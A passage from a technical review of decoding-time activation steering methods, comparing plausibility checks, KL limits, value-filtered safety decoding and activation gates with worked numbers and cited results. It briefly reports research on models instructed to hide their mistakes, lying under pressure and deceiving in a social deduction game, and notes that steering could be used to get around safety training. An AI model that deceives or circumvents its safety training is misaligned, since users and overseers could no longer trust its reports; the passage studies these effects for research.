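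An average of 0.26 could come from a model that is nearly certain of "Here" on a quarter of the requests and nearly certain of something else on the rest, so it doesn't show that the model was undecided on each one. "I" can also begin "I can help with that", so protecting the first token doesn't guarantee a refusal. Blocking a change to that token doesn't always prevent a refusal either, because the two answers may not differ until a few tokens later.

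Emphasising a refusal instruction gained only a few points in Kang and Kim's test, perhaps partly because the check blocked some corrections. The gain was largest at the loosest threshold they reported.

### A wrong answer given with confidence

The same thing can happen with facts. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, give the example of Llama-3.1-8B being asked for the national animal of Greenland. It first answered "Polar bear", which is correct. When the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses, it answered "Arctic fox". (The second prompt also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not be to blame.)

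In an invented example, the model gives "Arctic" a probability of 0.92 and "Polar" 0.05. β would have to drop to 0.054 for the check to admit "Polar".

Errors this confident are not rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, put a childlike message about a school project before each one, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the first token of the wrong answer had a probability of 0.9 or more in about 20% of these cases. At β = 0.5, steering could not correct any of them at that token. In the version without instruction tuning, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. The instruction-tuned result is more relevant because DIRECTER is meant for instruction-tuned models. Gemma-2-27B was about as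 confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

Without a plausibility check, steering can correct some errors of this kind. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that pointed from wrong answers toward right ones in 48 attention heads. On general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model had earlier shown that it knew the answer, and 5% to 7% of those where it had failed every attempt. They class 9% to 43% of the errors made despite knowing the answer as high-certainty, and the check would probably block corrections to most of those. It may block fewer corrections than these shares suggest, because some existing methods for reducing errors did disproportionately badly on the high-certainty cases.

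There is a good argument for accepting the loss. In the same experiments, models still correctly answered 86% to 96% of the questions they knew under the altered prompts, and right answers tend to be more confident than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 50 wrong, 10 of them confidently. If half of the 950 right answers are equally confident, a threshold loose enough to let steering fix those 10 errors also lets it change 475 right answers. Steering would have to be very good at telling the two groups apart to do more good than harm.

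The check therefore suits choices between options the model gives similar probabilities, such as "The" or "THE", or two possible answers. It is unsuitable for changing something the model does with high probability.

### Thresholds that adapt to the step

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CODE*, raised the problem of blocked tokens for contrastive decoding before DIRECTER existed. They argue that a fixed cut-off can remove a correct token simply because the model has little confidence in it. Their method is for models that answer questions about images. The model first writes a description of the image, then makes two predictions for each token, one from the image and one from the description alone. CODE contrasts the two and also uses them to set the threshold:

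β = ½ Σ (P(z) + Q(z)) · log₂(|P(z) − Q(z)|^0.3 + 1), summed over every token z

When the two distributions, P and Q, are identical, β is 0 and every token stays available. When each assigns all its probability to a different token, β is 1 and only the most likely token predicted from the image remains. The rule is meant to keep unlikely tokens when the predictions agree and remove more of them when they conflict.

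The small exponent makes the threshold much stricter than this description suggests. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and Q gives them 0.59 and 0.41, β is 0.32. With two tokens like these, β falls below the usual 0.1 only when the probabilities from P and Q differ by less than about 0.00015. So in most decoding steps, a rule designed to keep low-confidence tokens probably removes more of them than the fixed threshold does.

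That matters for interpreting the results. Kim and colleagues tested the adaptive threshold on MMVP, a benchmark of paired images that look alike to an image-recognition model:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, no contrast | 26.7% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Contrast, β fixed at 0.1 | 28.7% | 32.7% | 45.3% |
| Contrast, adaptive β | 32.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
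| Greedy, no contrast | 30.7% | 40.7% | 48.0% |

The adaptive threshold scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than the fixed one, and about the same as greedy decoding without contrast. A stricter threshold could explain this by making sampling nearly greedy. The full method, which also adapts the strength of the contrast at each step, reached 34.0%, 42.7% and 51.3%, so the contrast may provide a further gain.

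Im, Ali and Gupta (2025), in *Self-Aug*, make a similar complaint, that the usual rule looks only at the top token and ignores the rest of the distribution. They set β from the entropy H of the unmodified prediction:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(c · H))

Here c is a positive constant. β is 0.5 when the model is certain and falls toward 0 as its uncertainty grows. Replacing a fixed β of 0.1 with this rule raised the scores of three contrastive methods by 3% to 6% on a test of visual perception. The comparison uses sampling and has no greedy baseline, so the gain is open to the same doubt.

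Neither CODE's formula nor the entropy rule would let the refusal through. Suppose steering lowers the probability of compliance from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of the refusal from 0.06 to 0.66. Applied to the unsteered and steered distributions, CODE's formula gives a β of 0.86, stricter than DIRECTER's 0.5, and the threshold rises as steering corrects more. With this formula, DIRECTER would also lose the skip test, which uses only the unsteered distribution. The entropy rule keeps the skip test, but its threshold is highest when the model is confident, which is when a lower one would be needed.

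### Small departures add up

The check looks at one token at a time, so a text can drift a long way through steps that each pass. Under greedy decoding there is a limit on how far. Let m₁ be the highest unsteered probability at the first step, m₂ the highest at the second, and so on. A token that steering left unchanged has the highest probability at its step. A token that steering changed has at least β times the highest. The unsteered model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if steering changed k of the n tokens,

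P(text) ≥ β^k · m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ

The first factor shrinks quickly:

| Changed tokens | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 412 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,250 |

This is the worst case, in which every changed token only just passes. If each had 62.5% of the top probability, as "THE" did, 20 changes would give a factor of about 1 in 12,000. The bound does not hold with sampling, because the model can draw tokens that the check never tested.

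Even a factor of a million, spread over 388 tokens, raises perplexity by less than 4% compared with taking the top token at every step of the same text. That is the average length of DIRECTER's answers in Kang and Kim's efficiency tests. A fluency score would barely change, even if the changes to the tokens had reversed the meaning of the answer.

The bound uses maxima from the steered text, so it doesn't compare the steered answer with the one the model would have written without steering. The steered answer can be the more probable of the two. For example, if the unsteered token "The" has a probability of 0.40 and the best token after it has 0.30, the pair has a probability of 0.12. If the steered token "THE" has 0.25 and the best token after it has 0.90, that pair has 0.225.

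This dependence on the text so far is also how drift gets past the check, because later checks measure departures from a text that steering has already changed. Suppose an application emphasises an instruction to sound confident, and the model is writing about a medical treatment. The probabilities are invented:

| Text so far | Top unsteered token | Token that steering favours | Share of the top probability | Result at β = 0.5 |
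|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The treatment" | "may" (0.45) | "will" (0.25) | 56% | passes |
| "The treatment will help" | "most" (0.30) | "all" (0.16) | 53% | passes |
| "The treatment may help" | "some" (0.50) | "all" (0.01) | 2% | fails |

The last row shows what would have happened without the first change. "All" was implausible after "may help", but became plausible enough to pass once the model had written "will". Two accepted tokens turned "may help some patients" into "will help all patients". The model may then defend the claim without further steering. *HACK* cites research on this effect, called snowballing, in which a model follows an initial error with increasingly elaborate false explanations.

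DIRECTER could limit the total departure by summing log(m / p) over the tokens it writes, where p is each token's unsteered probability, and turning steering off once the sum reached a cap. This would take almost no extra computation, since DIRECTER already has both values. But a cap would miss the medical example, where two changes cause all the harm, and it could turn off useful steering in a long answer that needs many small corrections.

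### The check is neutral about aims

All of these errors occur because the check limits how far steering can move the model from its unsteered behaviour, whether or not the move is an improvement.

The check also inherits the model's biases, and the stronger a bias is, the less steering can do against it. Suppose that after "The engineer said that", the unsteered model gives "he" a probability of 0.60, "she" 0.20 and "they" 0.10. An application emphasises an instruction not to assume anyone's gender, and steering makes "they" the most likely token. At β = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.30, so the check rejects "they". If the application had instead emphasised an instruction to refer to engineers as men, "he" would have passed at any threshold.

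People could use DIRECTER to get around safety training, and Kang and Kim also warn that biased instructions could amplify a model's existing biases. They recommend using DIRECTER only within a wider safety system that includes content filters and continuous monitoring. Content filters can be used to check what a text says, which can't be done by comparing two token probabilities.

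## What other signals can decide when and how strongly to steer?

The plausibility check uses two probabilities from the unsteered distribution. A steering method could instead measure how far steering has moved the whole distribution, predict how safe the finished answer will be, or read the model's internal activations before it predicts any token. Some of these signals catch errors that the check misses, but most need labelled examples or a scoring program, and DIRECTER needs neither.

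### Measuring the whole distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃(z) · ln(p̃(z) / p(z)), summed over every token z

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and p̃ usually changes the result. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + p̃)/2:

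JS(p, p̃) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p̃ ‖ m)

It is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

Kang and Kim replaced DIRECTER's probability ratio with a limit on one of these divergences and kept the rest of the method unchanged. They used the three-run test on a fifth of IFEval, where the unsteered model averaged 72.6, and tuned the thresholds on separate prompts. In the table, ± marks the standard deviation across runs.

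| Acceptance test | Thresholds tried | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio (β) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 78.2 ± 0.8 (at 0.5) | 75.7 ± 0.5 (at 0.3) |
| JS divergence | 0.05 to 0.20 | 74.8 ± 0.9 (at 0.05) | 72.6 ± 2.2 (at 0.10) |
| KL divergence | 0.1 to 0.4 | 74.3 ± 1.2 (at 0.2) | 71.6 ± 2.3 (at 0.4) |

Every setting of the ratio beat every setting of the two divergences, but the test was small. It used a fifth of IFEval, about 108 prompts, so the 3.4-point gap between the best ratio and the best JS limit is roughly four prompts.

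Kang and Kim also write that the divergences are more sensitive than the ratio to the choice of threshold, but their numbers don't show this. The gap between the best and worst accuracy is 2.5 points for the ratio, 2.2 for JS and 2.7 for KL. As the JS limit loosens, accuracy goes from 74.8 to 72.6 to 74.6 to 73.3, which looks more like noise than a response to the threshold.

They attribute the lower accuracy to the way a divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary. Many small changes among unlikely tokens can push it over the limit, so the steered distribution is rejected even though its top token is fine. Under greedy decoding, this rejection matters only if steering has changed the top token.

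The capitals example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose steering eight layers gives "THE" 0.60, "The" 0.15, "Here" 0.08, "ALL" 0.03 and all other tokens 0.14. The last row below is the earlier step where the model spreads probability over many tokens and steering raises one of them from 0.9% to 1.5%, just above the token that was originally most likely.

| Steered distribution | KL(p̃ ‖ p) | JS | New top token's share of the top unsteered probability |
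|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers steered, "ALL" on top | 3.2 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 8 layers steered, "THE" on top | 0.305 | 0.07 | 62.5% |
| Undecided step | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 45% |

All the tests reject "ALL". At β = 0.5, the ratio test accepts the useful correction to "THE", but the best-scoring JS limit and every KL limit except the loosest (0.4) reject it. At the undecided step, only the ratio test rejects the change. It may be too cautious there, since a token with 45% of the top token's probability is hardly implausible.

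A KL limit does have an advantage under sampling, because DIRECTER's check tests only the top token. If KL(p̃ ‖ p) is held to 0.3, a token with an unsteered probability of 2% can rise to at most about 20%. That is still too high for a token like "ALL", but without the limit it could rise to nearly 50%.

### A skip test for KL

DIRECTER's skip test doesn't work with a divergence, which is one reason Kang and Kim prefer the ratio, but a KL limit has a skip test of its own. Let u be the most likely unsteered token and v the second most likely. The smallest KL(p̃ ‖ p) at which any token can draw level with u is

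−ln(1 − (√p(u) − √p(v))²)

The smallest shift that could change the greedy choice gives u and v equal probability and keeps the other tokens in their original proportions. If this shift exceeds the limit, no acceptable steered distribution can change the greedy choice, so the model can skip the steered pass.

With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the smallest KL divergence that could change the greedy choice is 0.16, so the model could skip this step under a limit of 0.1 but not under a limit of 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, steering cannot change the greedy choice when u has more than 71% of the probability. This threshold is close to the ratio test's 67% at β = 0.5. A KL test therefore need not be much slower than the ratio test, and its lower accuracy is a stronger reason not to use it.

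### The largest strength under a KL limit

The idea of weakening steering when the prediction moves too far predates DIRECTER. In 2024, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim proposed adjusting the strength of steering vectors by KL divergence. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version that picks the largest strength from a fixed list for which KL(p ‖ p̃) stays under a limit.

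Because p comes first, KL(p ‖ p̃) is large mainly when steering takes probability away from tokens that were likely before. If steering raises the probability of an unlikely token, the divergence increases mostly because the other tokens lose probability.

Zhao and colleagues steer agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. Their four benchmarks simulate household chores, online shopping, school science experiments and moving objects around a grid. The method stores hidden states from earlier successes and failures, finds the eight past tasks most like the new one, and builds a steering vector from the differences between their success and failure states.

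With Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 30.6 to 36.3. The better of two methods that used one fixed vector for a whole benchmark reached 31.9. The method also builds a new vector for every task, which could account for the entire gain, so it is hard to attribute any of it to the KL limit. Written task instructions alone scored slightly higher than steering, at 37.9, and combining the two reached 41.9.

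Choosing the strength took 130 milliseconds. All the preparation, which also included retrieval, building the vector and reading the prompt, took 293 milliseconds, compared with 294 for retrieving and reading written instructions. After that, steering added no measurable delay per token. This suggests that the method chooses a strength before it starts writing, which takes less computation than DIRECTER's loop but doesn't let the strength change from one token to the next.

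### Penalising divergence instead of limiting it

A penalty allows a large change if the benefit is large enough. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty in MISVO, a method that learns new steering vectors for every prompt. MISVO generates a batch of answers, scores them with a reward function, moves the vectors toward what the higher-scoring answers had in common, and repeats. Each position in the answer has its own vector, which MISVO adds just before the model computes the logits.

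The total KL divergence of an answer is awkward to optimise, because steering an early token also changes the text that all later predictions depend on. MISVO uses an approximation for small changes:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) ≈ ½ · (variance of the logit changes, with tokens weighted by p)

Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance and incurs no penalty, which is correct because softmax ignores such a shift. A penalty on the length of the steering vector would not make this distinction, because vectors of equal length can affect the prediction very differently. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for small enough vectors and a fixed answer length, the error in the penalty's gradient shrinks with the square of the steering size. The proof includes the effect of early tokens on later ones.

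The approximation is much worse for large changes. Take the capitals example and raise one logit until its token ties with "The":

| Token raised | Logit increase | Approximate KL | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "THE" | 0.47 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| "ALL" | 3.00 | 0.088 | 0.55 |

The approximation is close for the plausible token but understates the change for the implausible one by a factor of six. The plausibility check is meant to prevent this kind of change. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover large interventions.

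They measured reward and divergence on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The divergence is a sum over all the tokens of an answer, measured on text that the unsteered model wrote:

| Method | Reward | Total KL |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| The same steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | none |

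The penalty cut the divergence by about 70% without lowering the reward. It may also have raised the reward, but the gap between the first two rows is no larger than the standard error of each average, which is about 0.3 because rewards varied between prompts with a standard deviation above 3. Answers could run to 512 tokens, so a total divergence of 47.5 averages at least 0.09 per token. That is near the strictest KL limit Kang and Kim tried, but MISVO's divergence at a single token can be far higher.

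MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, including one tie with picking the best unsteered answer. On the open-ended writing tests, MISVO optimised against the same program that scored the final answers, so part of the gain there may reflect that program's quirks. The code tests are more reliable evidence because they count how many checks the generated code passes.

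MISVO needs far more computation than DIRECTER because it generates at least 256 answers per prompt. On the smallest model, this took 49 seconds and 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for picking the best of 256 unsteered answers. MISVO makes sense when a program can score the answer and the answer is worth waiting for.

### Predicting whether the answer will be safe

All the tests so far treat the unsteered model as the standard, which is a poor choice when that model is about to do something harmful. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) instead judge each token by the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model writes that token and then continues normally. They call this probability the value.

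The method draws several candidate tokens from the unsteered distribution, leaving the model's activations unchanged. It estimates the value of each candidate and writes the first one whose value is at least a threshold c. If none reaches c, it writes the candidate with the highest value.

In the earlier example of a harmful request, the plausibility check blocked a refusal because the unsteered model gave it a probability of only 0.06. The value filter could reject the token that begins compliance and accept the refusal, but only if the refusal is among the candidates, which happens 46% of the time with ten candidates. The unsteered model therefore still limits what the filter can do, though less strictly than under a plausibility threshold.

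The filter can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting text that is safe but useless. A string of random words is harmless and would get a high value. This matters little while the candidates come from the unsteered model, which rarely produces nonsense. If they came from a steered model, the filter would also need something like a plausibility check.

### How value filtering limits unnecessary interventions

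An intervention is unnecessary if it changes a response that would have been safe without it. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens when the value estimates are exact, and a simplified version of the argument uses only counting.

Suppose the unsteered model would write 1,000 responses to a prompt, and 900 of them would be safe. With the threshold at c = 0.3, consider the group of responses whose value drops below 0.3 at some point. Fewer than 30% of this group end safely, by the definition of value, so more than 70% end unsafely. Only 100 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, so the group has fewer than 143 members, and fewer than 43 of them are safe. The filter would therefore trigger on at most 4.8% of the 900 safe responses.

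In general, if p_safe is the share of responses to a prompt that are safe without intervention, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p_safe)/p_safe

Einbinder and colleagues average this over prompts. The bound is most useful when the model is already mostly safe. If only half of the responses are safe, the limit at c = 0.3 rises to 43%. Once c reaches p_safe, the formula gives 100% or more, so it no longer rules anything out.

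DIRECTER has no comparable guarantee. A high β restricts which tokens steering can introduce, but it doesn't limit how many good answers steering changes.

The exact value is unknown, so a small classifier estimates it from the model's hidden states, and the proof no longer applies directly. Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by calibrating c on a separate set of safe responses. They measure how often the estimated value would have triggered the filter on these responses, and set c to keep that rate under a chosen target. In their experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the target.

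The filter made responses safer on three datasets of risky prompts. In one comparison, it raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. But the calibration targets for those runs were 45%, 85% and 65%, which allowed the filter to disturb up to that share of the responses that were already safe. A target of 5% would probably bring a smaller improvement. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final responses, so any systematic error in its safety judgments would affect both.

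The filter still worked well when the estimates were poor. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to them, up to twice the normal variation within a response, and the share of harmless responses stayed between 85% and 94.5%. A method that raises or lowers every token's probability according to its estimated value did worse in 14 of 15 settings. Errors in the estimates affect every probability in that method, but they change a hard threshold's decision only for tokens whose value is close to c.

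### Staying within normal activations

Methods that read activations can decide at a middle layer, before the model has computed any next-token probabilities. They therefore need no second pass.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the largest strength that leaves the activation looking normal for the wanted behaviour. The method records the last-token activation for prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. To define what counts as normal, the method compresses the activations to fewer dimensions and marks out a region that holds 95% of the examples with the wanted behaviour.

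The method measures distance in this region as Mahalanobis distance, which is relative to how much the examples vary in each direction, so the same shift counts for more where they vary less. The condition for staying inside the region is quadratic in the strength α, so the method solves it with the quadratic formula and takes the larger root. If no strength reaches the region, the method uses the strength that comes closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples well.

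This rule uses the largest strength that keeps the activation inside the region, so it always moves the activation to the region's edge, even if the activation was already typical of the behaviour.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer only when needed. They train a simple classifier to separate, for example, honest responses from dishonest ones, and leave activations on the honest side of its decision boundary unchanged. They propose two corrections for the rest. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side, and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary.

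The difference is clearest with a single invented dimension. Honest activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, dishonest ones average 4, and the boundary is at 7:

| Activation before steering | In-Distribution Steering | StTP, target 10 | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9 | 13.9 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 15 | 15 |

In-Distribution Steering moves every activation to the edge of the honest region, even pulling back those already past it. StTP gives a full correction to an activation that barely missed the boundary. StMP makes small corrections to small deviations, so an error near the boundary should do less harm.

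### How well activation gates work

Vogels and colleagues tested their method on seven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, using a steering score called SPI (higher is better). The method averaged 0.70 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, against 0.43 for the stronger of two fixed strengths, and had the highest average on five of six models. It did much worse on some combinations of model and question set. On MMLU with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, for example, it scored −0.49, while a fixed strength scored up to 0.07.

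Vogels and colleagues report that their method gives the best balance between steering performance and perplexity in open-ended writing. But the method takes its region of normal activations from the last tokens of prompts and applies it to every token of an answer, where normal activations may look different.

Herbster and colleagues tested longer text more thoroughly. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes, then steered it toward honesty. Adding a fixed vector to every token restored much of the honesty, and so did both threshold methods. But the fixed vector lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. StMP preserved capability best and led to the least repetition.

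The honesty vector also worked in situations other than those it was derived from. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. In a social deduction game, steering the two impostors raised the other players' share of wins from 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP.

A plausibility check might have blocked many of these corrections. A model with a reason to deceive may give an honest token little probability. An activation gate can still allow steering toward that token because it doesn't use the token's probability, but for the same reason it can't screen out steered tokens that don't make sense. In principle, a method could use activations to decide whether to steer and then check the plausibility of the result. That would require the second pass again, and the check would again block corrections to confident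 predictions.

A gate can also fail on text unlike its training examples. On Llama, StTP with the honesty vector lowered capability scores. Herbster and colleagues traced this to neutral text, such as ordinary benchmark questions, whose activations fell near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of past failures, so the gate corrected tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. StMP lowered scores less, presumably because it barely moves activations close to the boundary.

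### The price of training data

The threshold methods need a modest amount of data. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios for honesty, each with an honest and a dishonest response that the model wrote itself, and 50 emotional prompts for compassion. They also had to search for a good layer and strength. Value filtering needs labelled responses to train its classifier and a separate set of safe responses for calibration.

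Preparing fifty examples is reasonable for a trait such as honesty, which an application might want in every conversation, but the requirement is a serious obstacle when a user asks for six asterisks between two jokes, because nobody has prepared examples of that. Kang and Kim make this objection to three earlier methods, CAST, ACT and SADI, which adapt their steering to the input but only toward traits that someone defined in advance. DIRECTER needs only the position of the instruction in the prompt.

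### Choosing when to steer, and the random control

A method can also keep the strength fixed and choose only when to steer. Bernoulli steering (2026) picks the tokens at random. *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) chooses them based on the trajectory of the generation.

Random selection is a useful baseline for any gate because steering fewer tokens usually does less damage, whichever tokens they are. If a gate steers 20% of the tokens and the text improves over constant steering, the improvement may come from steering at the right moments or from leaving the other 80% alone. Comparing the gate with a random one that steers at the same rate separates the two explanations.

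VERS (November 2026) shows why this control is worth running. Its gate, based on a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), saved 20.1% of tokens, while skipping at random saved 29.5%. The saving is therefore no evidence that the probe found the right places to skip. These percentages alone don't make random skipping the better method, because a saving is useful only if the answers stay equally good.

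DIRECTER has not been tested this way. Kang and Kim randomised the order of the layers and the choice of prompt tokens, but not the steps at which steering takes effect. A suitable control would record how many layers DIRECTER steers at each step of an answer, including the steps with none, then shuffle those numbers among the steps and generate the answer again without the check. This would change the timing of the steering while keeping the total amount the same.

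If timing matters as much as the argument for DIRECTER implies, shuffling should lower accuracy substantially. In the JSON task, strong steering would often be applied to the digits of a calculation instead of the opening brace. If accuracy hardly fell, most of the benefit would come from steering less often. Shuffling would also remove the plausibility test, so a second version should keep the test and randomly skip some of the steps where DIRECTER would have steered.

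### The signals side by side

The second column counts runs of the model beyond ordinary generation, and leaves out one-time preparation such as DIRECTER's layer ranking.

| Signal | Extra passes | Training data | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio (DIRECTER) | Up to 6 per token with 32 layers | None | The greedy token has at least β of the top unsteered probability |
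| KL limit | One per strength tried | None for the limit itself | The tested distribution stays within the limit |
| KL penalty (MISVO) | At least 256 full answers per prompt | None, but needs a reward function | No fixed limit at any token |
| Predicted safety | One per additional candidate token | Labelled responses and a calibration set | A capped share of safe responses change |
| Normal region of activations | None | Prompts with and without the behaviour | The activation stays in the region if any strength can reach it |
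| Activation boundary (StTP, StMP) | None | About 50 contrasting scenarios | Activations past the boundary stay unchanged at that layer |
| Random choice | None | None for the timing | Only the average rate of steering |
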